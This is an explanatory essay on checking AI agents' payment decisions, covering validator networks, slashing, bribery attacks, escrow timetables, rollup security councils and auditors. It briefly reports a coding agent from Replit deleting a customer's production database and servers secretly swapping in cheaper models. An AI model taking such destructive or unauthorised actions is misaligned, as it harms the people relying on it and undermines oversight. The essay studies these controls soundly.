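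3. Validators redo the task. One that wants to challenge the answer publishes the hash of an even number. Others can publish the hash of an odd number as camouflage.
4. After the deadline, the validators reveal their numbers and the provider reveals its secret.

The commit-reveal procedure in steps 3 and 4 stops a lazy validator from copying somebody else's challenge to claim part of the jackpot.

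If a check costs $2 and one task in a thousand has a planted error, a validator working alone needs an average jackpot of at least $2,000 to cover its costs. Customers pay for this through a tax that Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. A $2 decision would cost another $10 to $100, which is affordable when an agent is handling a $50,000 invoice, but not for most of its actions.

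An attacker can also try to drive validators away by shrinking their rewards. Each extra challenge to a planted error halves what every challenger receives, so that nobody profits by claiming the same jackpot under several names. The attacker can exploit this rule by challenging a planted error a hundred times, which leaves almost nothing for the honest validators. They may then quit, and the attacker can submit a false answer that nobody checks.

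Teutsch and Reitwießner reply that validators should choose their tasks at random and keep checking as long as their average income covers their costs. With an average of five honest validators per task, the chance that nobody checks a particular answer is below 1%. A deposit of about $340 would then satisfy the deterrence condition for the $50,000 invoice. But this relies on validators staying after somebody has emptied the jackpot. They also concede that no penalty can deter every attack, because Truebit has no way of measuring what a false answer is worth to someone outside the system. They leave the customer to set a suitable deposit.

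### Random double checks

In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) have a second server repeat the first server's work without seeing its answer, rather than judge whether that answer is right.

The customer sends a request to a randomly chosen server, A. With probability *p*, the customer also sends it to another random server, B, and compares hashes of the two answers. If the hashes match, both servers receive the usual reward, *R*. If they don't, all the servers in the network vote on who was at fault, and a two-thirds majority can take a stake of *S* from the dishonest one. The theorem about the verifier's dilemma doesn't apply, because B has to produce its own answer and can't just report "success".

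If running the model costs *C* and colluders control a share *r* of the servers, Zhang and Wang show that honesty is the only stable outcome when

*p* > *C* / ((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*))

For example, with a cost of $1, a reward of $2, a deposit of $100 and 20% of servers colluding, the network needs to double-check only 1.3% of requests.

However, this formula assumes that a server cheats only to collect its reward without doing the work. A server that can also steal $50,000 needs a much larger deposit. If the customer double-checks 5% of requests and one server in five is a confederate, the chance of catching the fraud is 4%, so the deposit has to exceed $1.2 million.

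Zhang and Wang also assume that two servers that aren't colluding give matching answers only if both are honest. This is reasonable for a long text from a large model, but not for an answer of "pay" or "refuse". If 95% of invoices are in order, a server that always writes "pay" will match an honest server 95% of the time. Two servers could also independently choose the same cheaper model, get identical text from the same random seed, and both earn the reward.

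Honest servers must also give identical answers, so Zhang and Wang require exactly repeatable arithmetic. When two answers differ, servers vote to decide the outcome, but they may have no better reason to redo the work than the validators in the original dilemma.

### Paying validators to agree

When nobody can cheaply establish the right answer, many networks reward validators for agreeing with the majority. Suppose each of the seven validators earns $10 for voting with the majority, a check costs $2, and 95% of invoices are in order. As long as the majority is right, a validator that checks every invoice makes $8 per invoice, while one that always votes "pay" without checking makes an average of $9.50.

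A penalty of more than $30 for each minority vote would make checking worthwhile. But if only one invoice in a thousand is bad, the penalty would have to exceed $1,990. A penalty that large would discourage honest validators who sometimes make mistakes.

The penalty works only if most of the other validators are checking. If they all vote "pay" by habit, the one validator that notices the double charge is outvoted and loses money for reporting it. The same happens if the others check honestly but believe the supplier's letter. A validator trying to maximise its income would therefore vote the way it expects the others to vote, even if it knows that answer is wrong. TRUST, the network that Huang and colleagues propose, has the same problem.

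Even with commit-reveal voting, a validator can guess that this month's invoices will get the same verdict as last month's. Zhao and colleagues make guessing unprofitable by both comparing validators' verdicts and planting cases. Under their payment rule, validators that check expect at least to cover their costs, and those that don't check can't expect a profit. This guarantee assumes that the other validators are honest, but Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much collusion the rule can withstand.

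### Bittensor

Bittensor is the largest test of paying for agreement in AI. It is a blockchain network divided into "subnets", each a market for one kind of AI work, such as translation. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that, at the time, miners received 41% of new TAO, the network's currency, validators and their backers 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%.

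Yuma consensus, the rule for combining the scores, weights each validator by its stake. Suppose four validators hold 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The software caps every score at the highest value that validators with at least half the stake have matched or exceeded. Those who gave 0.3 or more hold 60%, but those who gave 0.6 or more hold only 35%, so the cap is 0.3. This lowers the two highest scores to 0.3, and the miner's stake-weighted score is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.26.

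The ceiling on scores stops a small validator from enriching a friend with an inflated score, but a validator with 55% of the stake can set the ceiling alone. Validators also earn more when their scores are close to the consensus, and their backers share the income.

#### Copying the scores

The scores appear on the blockchain, so a validator can submit the previous round's consensus instead of measuring the miners itself. This is called weight copying. The copier may even earn more than an honest validator with the same stake, because its scores are closer to the consensus than independent measurements, which vary slightly.

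Bittensor's main countermeasure is commit-reveal. A subnet can keep new scores encrypted for a set period, so copiers have only old ones to work from. This hurts copiers only if miners' performance changes in the meantime. If the same miners stay on top for weeks, copying last week's scores works almost as well as copying today's.

Lui and Sun suggest discouraging weight copying by giving more of the reward to validators with a high "validator trust" score. This seems likely to have the opposite effect, because validator trust measures how closely a validator's scores match the median, and copiers match it very well.

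#### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun, who work for another decentralised AI company, FLock.io, analysed 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets were enough for a 51% majority.

These figures include miners' wallets, which don't vote. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Control could be even more concentrated than that, because one person can own several wallets. But much of a validator's stake may belong to backers who could move it elsewhere.

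Validators' rewards correlated strongly with their stake (about 0.80 to 0.95) and less strongly with their agreement scores (about 0.50). Miners' rewards correlated only weakly with validators' assessments of their work (0.10 to 0.30), so the quality of their work made little difference to their pay.

Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the level of the 88th percentile. When they applied this cap to their data, a majority required about 20% of wallets instead of 1% to 2%. But they assumed the same wallets, with the same stakes, as before the cap. In a live network, a rich validator could split its stake among many wallets to stay below the cap, unless each new wallet was expensive.

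The measurements end in early 2025, the day before an upgrade called dynamic TAO changed how Bittensor values subnets. Lui and Sun expected the upgrade to have a material effect on concentration, so the measurements can't establish how concentrated the stake is in 2026. According to Bittensor's documentation in May 2026, as cited in *Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value* (2026), the consensus rule still clipped scores at a threshold of half the stake, so a majority holder would still be able to set the ceiling.

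### The price of four votes

A supplier that doesn't own enough stake can try to buy votes. *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024) describes the usual test as whether an attack costs more than it earns. In a typical blockchain where validators lose their whole stake for voting twice, an attack costs at least a third of the total stake.

Suppose each of the seven validators has deposited $20,000 and four votes decide the verdict. If all four lose their deposits for a false verdict, the supplier has to offer them more than $80,000 in total, which is too much for a $50,000 fraud but could be worthwhile for two such invoices, worth $100,000. If nobody can prove that the verdict was false, the validators keep their deposits, and a bribe of a few dollars each may be enough.

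#### A bribe that costs nothing

A cleverer bribe may cost the supplier nothing. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose each validator earns $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The right verdict on the double charge is "refuse". The supplier promises $11 to every validator that votes "pay", but only if the majority votes "refuse". A smart contract can hold the money, so the validators don't have to trust the supplier.

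| The other six validators | A vote for "refuse" earns | A vote for "pay" earns |
|---|---|---|
| At least four vote "refuse" | $10 | $11, from the supplier |
| Three vote each way | $10 | $10 |
| At least four vote "pay" | $0 | $10 |

Voting "pay" is never worse and usually better, whatever a validator expects the others to do. If all seven reason this way, they vote "pay" and each collect the normal $10 from the network. The supplier gets $50,000 and owes nothing, because the majority didn't vote "refuse". If the bribe fails, at most three validators voted "pay", so the supplier owes at most $33.

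The attack is named after the promised bribe, which is the normal reward, *p*, plus a small extra amount, ε. Validators who care about their reputation or honesty may ignore the bribe, and *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) still classes the attack as theoretical. Buterin notes that Bitcoin mining is open to a similar bribe and has survived. That may be because attackers can't be sure that everyone will respond to the bribe.

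#### Secret ballots

Bribing validators is less attractive if the supplier can't see how each one voted, since a validator could vote "refuse" and still claim the money. Commit-reveal isn't enough, because the votes eventually become public and the supplier can pay afterwards. Votes have to stay secret permanently, and validators must be unable to prove how they voted even if they want to.

But then the network can't penalise an individual validator for a false verdict either. MACI, a voting system that Buterin proposed in 2019, gives a coordinator the key to decrypt the votes and requires a cryptographic proof that the count is correct. The coordinator can't falsify the result, but could tell the supplier how each validator voted. This brings back a trusted party, though one with less power than a single checker.

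#### Appeals to a larger panel

The bank could appeal to a panel of 15, and then to one of 31. This alone adds little protection against bribery, because at $11 a vote, a failed bribe of the panel of 31 would cost the supplier at most 15 × $11 = $165. Larger panels do help when dishonest validators were picked for the first panel by chance. *VeriLLM* (2025) includes a formula for the size of the second panel. If each validator independently has a 70% chance of returning the right result, a panel of 58 is enough for a 99% chance of a correct majority.

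Buterin considers letting each panel decide which members of the previous panel deserved a reward. In theory, the supplier then has to corrupt every future panel. But if it can convince people that it will bribe one later panel, the earlier panels have a reason to cooperate with it, since they expect that panel to reward them.

#### Penalties for erring together

Buterin prefers an idea from Paul Sztorc, in which validators make large deposits and the minority loses more of them the closer the vote is. A lone dissenter might lose a few dollars, but after a vote of four to three, the three might lose their whole deposits. The supplier then has to promise enough to cover the lost deposits. With deposits of $20,000, it needs slightly over $60,000 available for three validators, compared with $33 before. The bribe still costs nothing if it succeeds, but a supplier without much money can't make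 the promise credible.

Ethereum uses a different rule for its own validators, which punishes a conspiracy more heavily than an isolated mistake. When a validator is slashed for signing contradictory votes, the main penalty is a percentage of its stake. That percentage is roughly three times the share of all stake slashed at around the same time, up to 100%. On a panel of seven with equal deposits, one validator caught alone would lose 43% of its deposit, and three caught together would lose everything.

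Sztorc's rule penalises AI validators in the minority, even if they are right. Ethereum's rule needs proof of who was at fault, and it would penalise honest validators most heavily when they share a model and make the same mistake. That penalty would at least give operators a reason to choose different models.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025, people disputed the answer that token holders had voted for to settle a question on Polymarket, a market for bets on future events. The question was whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April, and bettors had about $7 million at stake.

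Polymarket uses a system called UMA to decide who has won. Somebody proposes an answer and deposits a bond, which CoinDesk (2025) put at $750. Anyone can dispute the answer during a challenge window, but *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Disputes go to holders of UMA's token, who vote by commit-reveal over two to four days. Voters lose some of their tokens if they vote against the answer that wins the vote, which UMA treats as the correct one.

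The market settled on "yes", although the two countries had not reached a deal. Cointelegraph reported that Vladimir S., a cryptocurrency threat researcher, had accused one large token holder of manipulating the vote to profit from the bets. According to his post on X, the holder cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts.

Polymarket denied that the result was a "market failure", stood by UMA's voting process and refused refunds, CoinDesk reported. But it admitted that the result was unexpected and that the market had settled too soon, since nobody had confirmed a deal. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* took the critics' side.

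Even if the accusation is accurate, a quarter of the votes could not have decided the matter alone, so other holders must have voted "yes" too. They may have been part of the scheme, misread the question, or decided that following a large holder was safer than risking a penalty. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, describes this last danger and cites the Ukraine market as an example. Commit-reveal can't prevent it, because a large holder can announce how it intends to vote.

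According to the same survey, five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes in late 2025, and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a proposal. A successful attack may also lower the token's price and so make the next attack cheaper, according to the survey.

Some disputes arise without any manipulation. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (December 2025) describes a bet on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of 2025. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers in November. Traders disagreed about whether this counted as going live, and the question went to a vote. Honest voters could disagree too, so penalising the losing side would punish some of them for reading the question differently.

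### Faults that anyone can prove

Slashing is safest for an objective fault, meaning one that an outsider can confirm from the evidence without taking the panel's word for it. The seven validators' possible faults differ a good deal in this respect:

| What the validator did | Evidence | Suitable for slashing? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed both "approved" and "rejected" for the same action | The two signatures | Yes |
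| Confirmed a model's answer that a re-run contradicts | The prompt, weights, seed and software | Yes, if runs are exactly repeatable |
| Rejected an answer that was close to the rounding limit | Two slightly different runs | Only with a wide margin |
| Failed to reveal its vote in time | The shared ledger | A small amount, since its computer may have crashed |
| Called a wasteful purchase sensible | Other people's opinions | No |

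Slashing suits AI mainly when a computation can be re-run exactly. In *EigenAI* (2026), a randomly drawn committee regenerates a disputed answer inside protected hardware and compares it with the original byte by byte. If at least two-thirds of the committee find a mismatch, the provider loses its stake, part of which goes to the challengers and the committee. A dishonest committee could still penalise an honest provider, but anyone with the same model, inputs and software could repeat the run and show that the committee was wrong. A vote on whether a purchase was sensible can't be checked this way.

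Large deposits also make false alarms expensive. A provider that handles 300 invoices a week, with 5% of them checked, faces 15 checks. If one check in 10,000 fails because of rounding and costs the provider its $950,000 deposit, an honest provider loses an average of $1,425 a week. It would have to add this to its prices or leave. EigenAI's cheaper "light audits" avoid this risk because they cannot lead to slashing.

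Some designs nonetheless slash validators for their judgements. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes committees that decide whether an add-on for an AI agent is malicious, with penalties for incorrect verdicts. In a simulation of 600 rounds, honest auditors gained stake while malicious ones lost nearly all of theirs. This is evidence of how the penalties affect auditors who repeatedly and knowingly vote falsely, but much weaker evidence of how they affect careful auditors who disagree about a borderline add-on.

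For the judgement claim, the bank could borrow an idea from Truebit and mix in old invoices whose outcome it already knows, including some proven frauds. It could pay validators a fixed fee and stop hiring those that approve too many of the frauds. Validators would then lose future income for repeated bad work, without risking their deposit over one honest disagreement. The old invoices would have to look like current ones, and the bank couldn't use them to measure how well validators recognise a new kind of fraud.

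## Acting on a verdict and correcting a wrong one

Even honest, well-paid validators will sometimes approve a double charge or refuse a proper invoice. The cost of a mistake depends largely on whether the money has left the account before anyone notices, so the bank has to decide how much to check before it pays.

### Checking before or after

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action and how long the check takes.

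| | The check takes seconds | The check takes minutes or days |
|---|---|---|
| The action can be undone | Deleting a database with a working backup: check the permission first | Releasing software: give it to a few users, keep testing, and restore the old version if it fails |
| The action can't be undone | Publishing a message: check it first | Sending a payment: hold the money until the check is finished |

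An action's place in this grid can change. Without a backup, the deletion belongs in the bottom row. Restoring old software doesn't repair data that the new version has corrupted. Designers can also move an action up a row by adding a stage that is easy to reverse, such as holding the invoice payment in escrow.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends finding the decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect, such as a deployment or a change to data, and naming the person who owns it. For the invoice, that decision is to release the money, not the model's answer of "pay". If nobody owns the decision, there is no one to refer a disputed check to.

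*RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) describes a procurement agent that decides a $40,000 part meets the specification and pays before anyone has checked its judgement. In the paper's protocol, a settlement stays provisional until the evidence is strong enough, the validators have resolved their disagreements and the time for appeals has run out.

### A timetable for the invoice

Suppose the purchasing agent submits the $50,000 invoice on a Monday at 9:00. A cautious scheme might run as follows:

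| Stage | Time | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Monday 9:00, a few seconds | A wrong account, an amount over the limit, a withdrawn permission | A second charge under a new invoice number |
| Re-run of the model's decision | Monday 9:01 to 9:10 | A cheaper model or an altered answer | A letter that deceives the same model twice |
| Escrow and challenge window | Monday 9:10 to Wednesday 9:10 | Missing chairs or a double charge | Anything that nobody looks into |
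| Panel of seven, if someone objects | By Thursday 9:10 | A mistake in the original decision | A mistake by a panel that is bribed or unluckily drawn |
| Appeal to a panel of 21 | Lodged by Friday 9:10, decided by the next Monday 9:10 | A bad draw for the first panel | An error that all the models share |

A cryptographic proof could replace the re-run if the decision is short enough. If nobody objects, the supplier gets paid on Wednesday. A dispute that goes through every stage takes a week. If the larger panel misses its deadline, a named person should decide instead.

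At 5% interest, holding $50,000 costs about $7 a day, or $14 for the two-day window and $48 for the full week. A company with 300 such invoices a week would have about $4.3 million in escrow at any time, which would cost roughly $214,000 a year. It could avoid most of this cost if its suppliers allowed 30 days for payment and the agent submitted invoices early. At $2 a check, the first panel would add $14 and the appeal $42.

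The escrow must also match each verdict to the right piece of work. One contributor to a forum discussion of the ERC-8004 draft by De Rossi and colleagues listed four conditions for releasing money: a group vote, a re-run by a third party that both sides trust, evidence from secure hardware, or a waiting period that ends without a dispute. The contributor also found that an early implementation identified work only by a hash of its data, so a server could get approval for an easy task and use it to claim the payment for a harder one.

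This problem affects more than one draft. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems and standards in a survey of agent economies, also titled *SoK*. An approval did not fully establish that the work met its terms in any of them, though seven offered limited support for that conclusion under extra assumptions. An escrow contract can follow its code and still pay for bad work because the approval was weak.

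### Where seven days come from

An optimistic rollup is a separate blockchain that processes transactions cheaply and posts the results to Ethereum. The challenge window for these results is commonly about seven days.

L2BEAT, which monitors rollups, explains in *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* that the window is this long to protect users if most of Ethereum's validators conspire to keep a challenger's messages off the blockchain, not because disputes have many rounds. L2BEAT allows one day to notice the conspiracy, five days to agree on and install a version of Ethereum that removes the conspirators, and one day to carry out the dispute.

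Many rollups also have a security council, a small group that can change the code in an emergency. On 30 April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* reduced the minimum challenge window for these rollups from seven days to five. L2BEAT reasoned that a council with instant powers is a more likely danger than a conspiracy among most of Ethereum's validators. The new window allows one day for an attacker who bribes validators to leave out a challenge, and four days for network failures. The worst such failure in Ethereum's history lasted about 12 hours.

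A wait of five or seven days is long for an agent that acts in seconds. Suppose an agent buys market data, uses it to order parts and then books a lorry. If it must wait seven days for each payment to become final before moving on, the job takes three weeks. People who move money out of rollups usually pay an intermediary to advance it and wait in their place. An intermediary could do the same for an agent, but it would have to check the model's answer itself or charge for the risk that the answer is wrong.

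The invoice can have a shorter window because nobody would corrupt most of Ethereum's validators to steal $50,000. It mainly has to give the warehouse time to count the chairs and a challenger time to re-run the decision and object. However, if one contract holds the escrow for thousands of companies, the designers should base the window on its total balance, since an attacker could try to take all of it at once.

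### Faster payments and human holds

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes three tiers of checking. A hash comparison is enough for outputs that are always the same for the same input. For high-value tasks, several agents repeat the work and compare results. People review contested outputs. Separately, software called the Guardian monitors for unusual behaviour and can freeze a task until a human panel has reviewed it.

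The bank could set similar tiers by amount. It might pay $50 after the rule check alone, re-run the decision for $5,000, and use escrow for $50,000. It would need to add up payments to each supplier, or a fraudster could split one large invoice into hundreds of small ones. It could also pay at once when a cryptographic proof and a hardware attestation agree, and use the full window only when they don't, but neither check would catch the double charge.

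*AESP* (2026) holds an action for a person whenever it breaks the agent's policy. The person can approve, reject or change it, and has 30 minutes by default. If they don't answer in time, the request fails, whereas an optimistic escrow releases the money if nobody objects. Refusal is the safer default for a large payment to a new account, but it could be expensive if the agent is ordering a spare part at night for a stopped factory.

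The number of cases sent for human review also has to be manageable for the reviewers. Sending 5% of 300 weekly invoices to a person means 15 reviews a week, which one employee can probably manage. Sending 5% of 100,000 daily actions means 5,000 reviews a day, and reviewers facing that many will probably start approving them by habit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore treats a percentage as incomplete unless the policy also gives the expected number of cases. Each case should come with the evidence, the available options, and the reason software couldn't decide.

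### When a bad payment gets through

If the bank discovers a false acceptance while the money is in escrow, it can return the money to the company. Once the money has left escrow, the company has to ask the supplier to return it or go to court. Slashing the validators may not help the company, because the network's rules may destroy their deposits or give them to challengers. A company that wants compensation should check before it signs up that the contract sends slashed deposits to the injured party.

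Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose a fund for this purpose, paid for by the provider of the agent:

1. The provider writes a promise as a program, for instance that the agent will pay only suppliers on a list. It deposits a reserve and fixes the payout for breaking the promise.
2. Software records the agent's actions and sends the user a signed hash after every record.
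3. A user who finds a violation files a claim and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier. If it doesn't, or if the record fails to match the hashes, the user wins.
5. Otherwise the verifier runs the program on the record. The user receives the payout and the bond if the promise was broken, and loses the bond to the provider if it wasn't.

The three-day rule is useful because the provider holds the evidence and would otherwise benefit from losing it. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When the agents' software recorded permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate to 7.4%. Many of the missed violations depended on something said only in ordinary conversation.

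A payment of $80,000 would break a promise to stay below $60,000, so the company could claim, but the double charge might not break any promise. The payout is also a fixed sum rather than the amount lost. In one example, each claim pays 0.1 ether from a reserve of 1 ether, so anyone after the first ten claimants has to wait until the provider adds money. The design assumes that the provider has installed the recording software correctly and that the verifier is honest.

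Without such a fund, most of the loss usually stays with the company whose agent paid. Hua and colleagues cite OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, which cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A company that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000 under such a cap, even if the provider accepted full blame, and would lose the remaining $44,000. After a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database, Replit's chief executive promised a refund, but the customer depended on his goodwill to get it.

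### When a good payment is refused

A false rejection harms the supplier first. If the chairs arrived, the company still owes the money and may also owe a late fee. An agent selling its work to a stranger is in a weaker position than the supplier, because it may have no enforceable contract and no practical way to take back what it delivered.

Designers have paid less attention to this mistake. *SoK* found no established way to proceed in two escrow systems, ACP from Virtuals and the draft standard ERC-8183, if the evaluator refuses to accept good work. A deadline after which a second evaluator takes over would help. The escrow could also release the undisputed part of the payment. If 180 of the 200 chairs arrived, the supplier could receive $45,000 immediately and dispute the other $5,000.

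Appeals need protection too. Ruan and Zhang have a panel of at least five people make the final decision, and recommend seven. Nobody with a link to the agents involved may sit on the panel, and nobody may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. They calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67% to 80% of the value at stake, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. That follows only if the briber can steal less than this share. Someone who could take everything would still make a profit of 20% to 33% of the value at stake.

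AgentCity also has an insurance fund, paid for by its fees and penalties. Under the default settings, $51,000 comes in each month and $98,700 goes out, so the fund would run out of money unless the people in charge changed the settings. The planned experiment replaces the human panel with fixed rules, so it can't show how consistently people would decide appeals.

### Splitting the ledger

Validators can lie in ways that people can recognise but a smart contract cannot. If a dishonest majority reports that a bitcoin costs $1, for example, the contract cannot detect the lie because it has no way to check outside prices itself (the oracle problem). EigenLayer calls such cases intersubjective faults and has proposed a remedy. A challenger puts up a deposit and creates a second version of EigenLayer's token, EIGEN, that leaves out the dishonest validators' holdings. Users, exchanges and services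 then choose which version to accept. If they choose the new one, the dishonest validators are left with old tokens that hardly anyone wants.

This could deter a majority that no vote can punish, but it suits only large and obvious lies. Outsiders can't tell whether an invoice charges twice for one delivery without the company's private records. A new token also doesn't recover money from the supplier's bank account. Exchanges strongly influence the outcome, since people will find it hard to use a version that no exchange lists.

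Ethereum split in 2016, after a thief took money from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's code had allowed the withdrawal, so people had to judge whether it was theft. Most of the community adopted a changed ledger that returned the money, while others kept the original, which became Ethereum Classic. A commenter on L2BEAT's post about challenge windows notes that the fork took nearly a month, longer than the five days that L2BEAT allows.

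### Who can change the rules

Each remedy so far relies on a contract whose code somebody may be able to replace. The holder of an upgrade key could change the escrow so that it pays the wrong account, or remove the appeal. A pause switch can stop a theft but can also freeze every legitimate payment. Whoever publishes the validators' software has similar power if all seven validators install updates automatically, because a bad release would change all seven verdicts.

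These powers are common in rollups. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) found that about 86% of projects allowed instant upgrades without giving users time to leave. In about half, the parties that post results to Ethereum could freeze withdrawals.

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) grades rollups by how much control remains with people. A Stage 0 rollup is under the full control of a few parties. At Stage 1, only a compromise of at least 75% of the security council, or a bug, should be able to block withdrawals indefinitely or let false ones through. At Stage 2, code is in control, and the council may act only on errors that the contracts themselves can detect. Arbitrum One, the largest rollup, was at Stage 1 in April 2026:

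| | Stage 1 minimum | Arbitrum One | Stage 2 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge window | 5 days | 6 days 8 hours | 7 days |
| Time to leave before an ordinary upgrade | 7 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| Emergency upgrade by the council | At once | At once | At once, but only for errors detected on the blockchain |

Arbitrum One's odd window was an accident. According to L2BEAT, its developers assumed Ethereum adds a block every 13 seconds, and the interval later fell to 12. Base, another large rollup, also shortened its withdrawal delays in an upgrade activated on 25 June 2026.

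Large sums depend on these arrangements. L2BEAT's *Value Secured* listed $15.17 billion on Arbitrum One on 4 April 2026, about half of the $30.64 billion on all rollups. A proposal to Arbitrum's token holders, reproduced by Goverland, describes a council of 12 people, any nine of whom could change the code without delay. The ten days' notice therefore protects users from ordinary upgrades, but not from nine council members or from a thief with nine of their keys, four more than the Ronin theft needed.

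Supporters of emergency powers justify them by the risk of bugs. Suppose a serious bug in the escrow contract has a 2% chance of appearing in a given year, and attackers have a 0.5% chance of taking over the council that holds these powers. If the council can stop every bug in time, it reduces the yearly risk of theft from 2% to 0.5%. Once years of use and auditing have reduced the risk from bugs to 0.1%, the council becomes the greater danger. L2BEAT makes the same general argument and warns that a team can easily build a Stage 2 rollup that is very unsafe because its code is experimental.

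Critics answer that temporary powers tend to stay. *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)* argues that even Stage 2 rollups fall short of Ethereum's own security because their councils keep some authority. A council can also make mistakes, come under pressure from a government, or favour its friends in a dispute. If it can reverse any verdict, the bank ultimately depends on the council rather than the validators.

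A reasonable compromise for an agent's escrow is to make it easier to pause payments than to release money or replace the code. A two-day pause might take three of 12 council members, while the other actions would take nine members and a public delay. The pause should end automatically unless a larger group renews it, because otherwise three members could withhold every supplier's money indefinitely. The delay before an upgrade should also be longer than the longest possible dispute. Under the timetable above, an invoice can spend a week in escrow, so seven days' notice would leave the company almost no time to withdraw before the new rules applied.

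## When a network is better than a single auditor

If a council can overrule the validators, the company might ask why it is paying seven of them. One competent auditor could check the same invoice, and that would be enough for most purchases, so a network has to offer something the auditor can't.

### What each does better

The main advantage of a network is that no single party decides the outcome. A supplier or government can control a single auditor's verdict through bribery or threats. If the bank requires five signatures out of seven, the supplier has to win over five operators, and the government may have to put pressure on operators in several countries. The panel can also keep working if an operator goes bankrupt or loses its servers.

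Outsiders can also repeat a mechanical check themselves. Testing an auditor's opinion is harder, because someone must first persuade the company to open its files to a second auditor.

The company may have good reasons to keep those files private. If each party that sees an invoice has a 1% chance of leaking it, a panel of seven has an almost 7% chance. Few companies would send their contracts and staff emails to seven strangers, but many already show them to an auditor. An auditor can also ask about anything odd, such as the supplier's registered address being the warehouse clerk's flat, whereas a validator normally checks only the claim it has received.

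A single auditor can also have more to lose. A firm that earns $2 million a year from its reputation risks far more by taking a bribe than four validators with deposits of $20,000 each. Clients can sue the firm, and in a licensed profession the regulator can revoke its licence. These risks don't always prevent bad audits. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its audits of the energy company Enron.

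Networks make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Suppose the bank requires five signatures and six validators approve the double charge. Each of the six can truthfully say that the payment would have gone through without its vote. If a court split the $50,000 loss equally, each would owe about $8,300, which may be less than it costs to sue a foreign company. One company could guarantee the network's verdicts, but it would then want to supervise the validators, which would in effect make it an auditor with subcontractors.

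The auditor is also usually cheaper, because it does the work once and benefits from the economies of scale that Budish described for trust backed by law.

### Trade between strangers' agents

Suppose the purchasing agent finds another agent online selling a file of market prices for $40. A contract is of little use, because the seller may be anonymous or live abroad, and $40 is too little to justify a court case. Reputation helps when people trade repeatedly under names that are hard to replace, but on the ERC-8004 registers, reputations were very cheap to fake. Escrow holds the money until the file arrives, but someone still has to decide whether the file is what the buyer ordered.

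A network can supply a judge that neither side picked. But at $2 a check, a panel of seven costs $14, or 35% of a $40 purchase. If 5% of sellers cheat and the panel catches all of them, it saves the buyer an average of 5% of each purchase, so it pays for itself only on purchases above $280. If the panel is called only when a buyer complains, and buyers dispute one purchase in twenty, the average cost falls to 70 cents per purchase, but the buyer then has to notice the fraud.

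Some of these disputes don't need a judge. If the order specifies 10,000 rows in a certain format, the escrow program can count the rows and check the format, but it can't verify that the prices are accurate.

Many buyers will also have a simpler option, a marketplace that settles disputes and bans cheats. The marketplace is a single authority with a business to protect, and for small purchases it will usually work better than a validator network. A network becomes more attractive when there is reason to distrust the marketplace, for instance because it also sells price data and competes with the seller.

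The company has an enforceable contract for a $50,000 invoice from a known supplier. That leaves the network a fairly narrow market of purchases worth a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, between people in different countries who would not accept each other's choice of arbitrator.

### AI companies and the public

The public wants to know things like whether an AI company's safeguards are good enough and how it uses its most capable models internally. An auditor is better suited to these questions than a network, because most of the evidence is in confidential code, logs and staff discussions that somebody has to interpret.

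Lawmakers have begun to develop that route through SB 315 in Illinois and a registry of auditors in California. A registry can show the public who may carry out an audit, but not how thorough an audit was. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. Under the bill, developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours.

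At the White House in September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord that promises internal and external review. In *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, thezvi counts this as some real progress, although the commitments are voluntary.

#### Evaluators inside the company

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators might see a problem while staff are still arguing about it, months before it would appear in an annual report.

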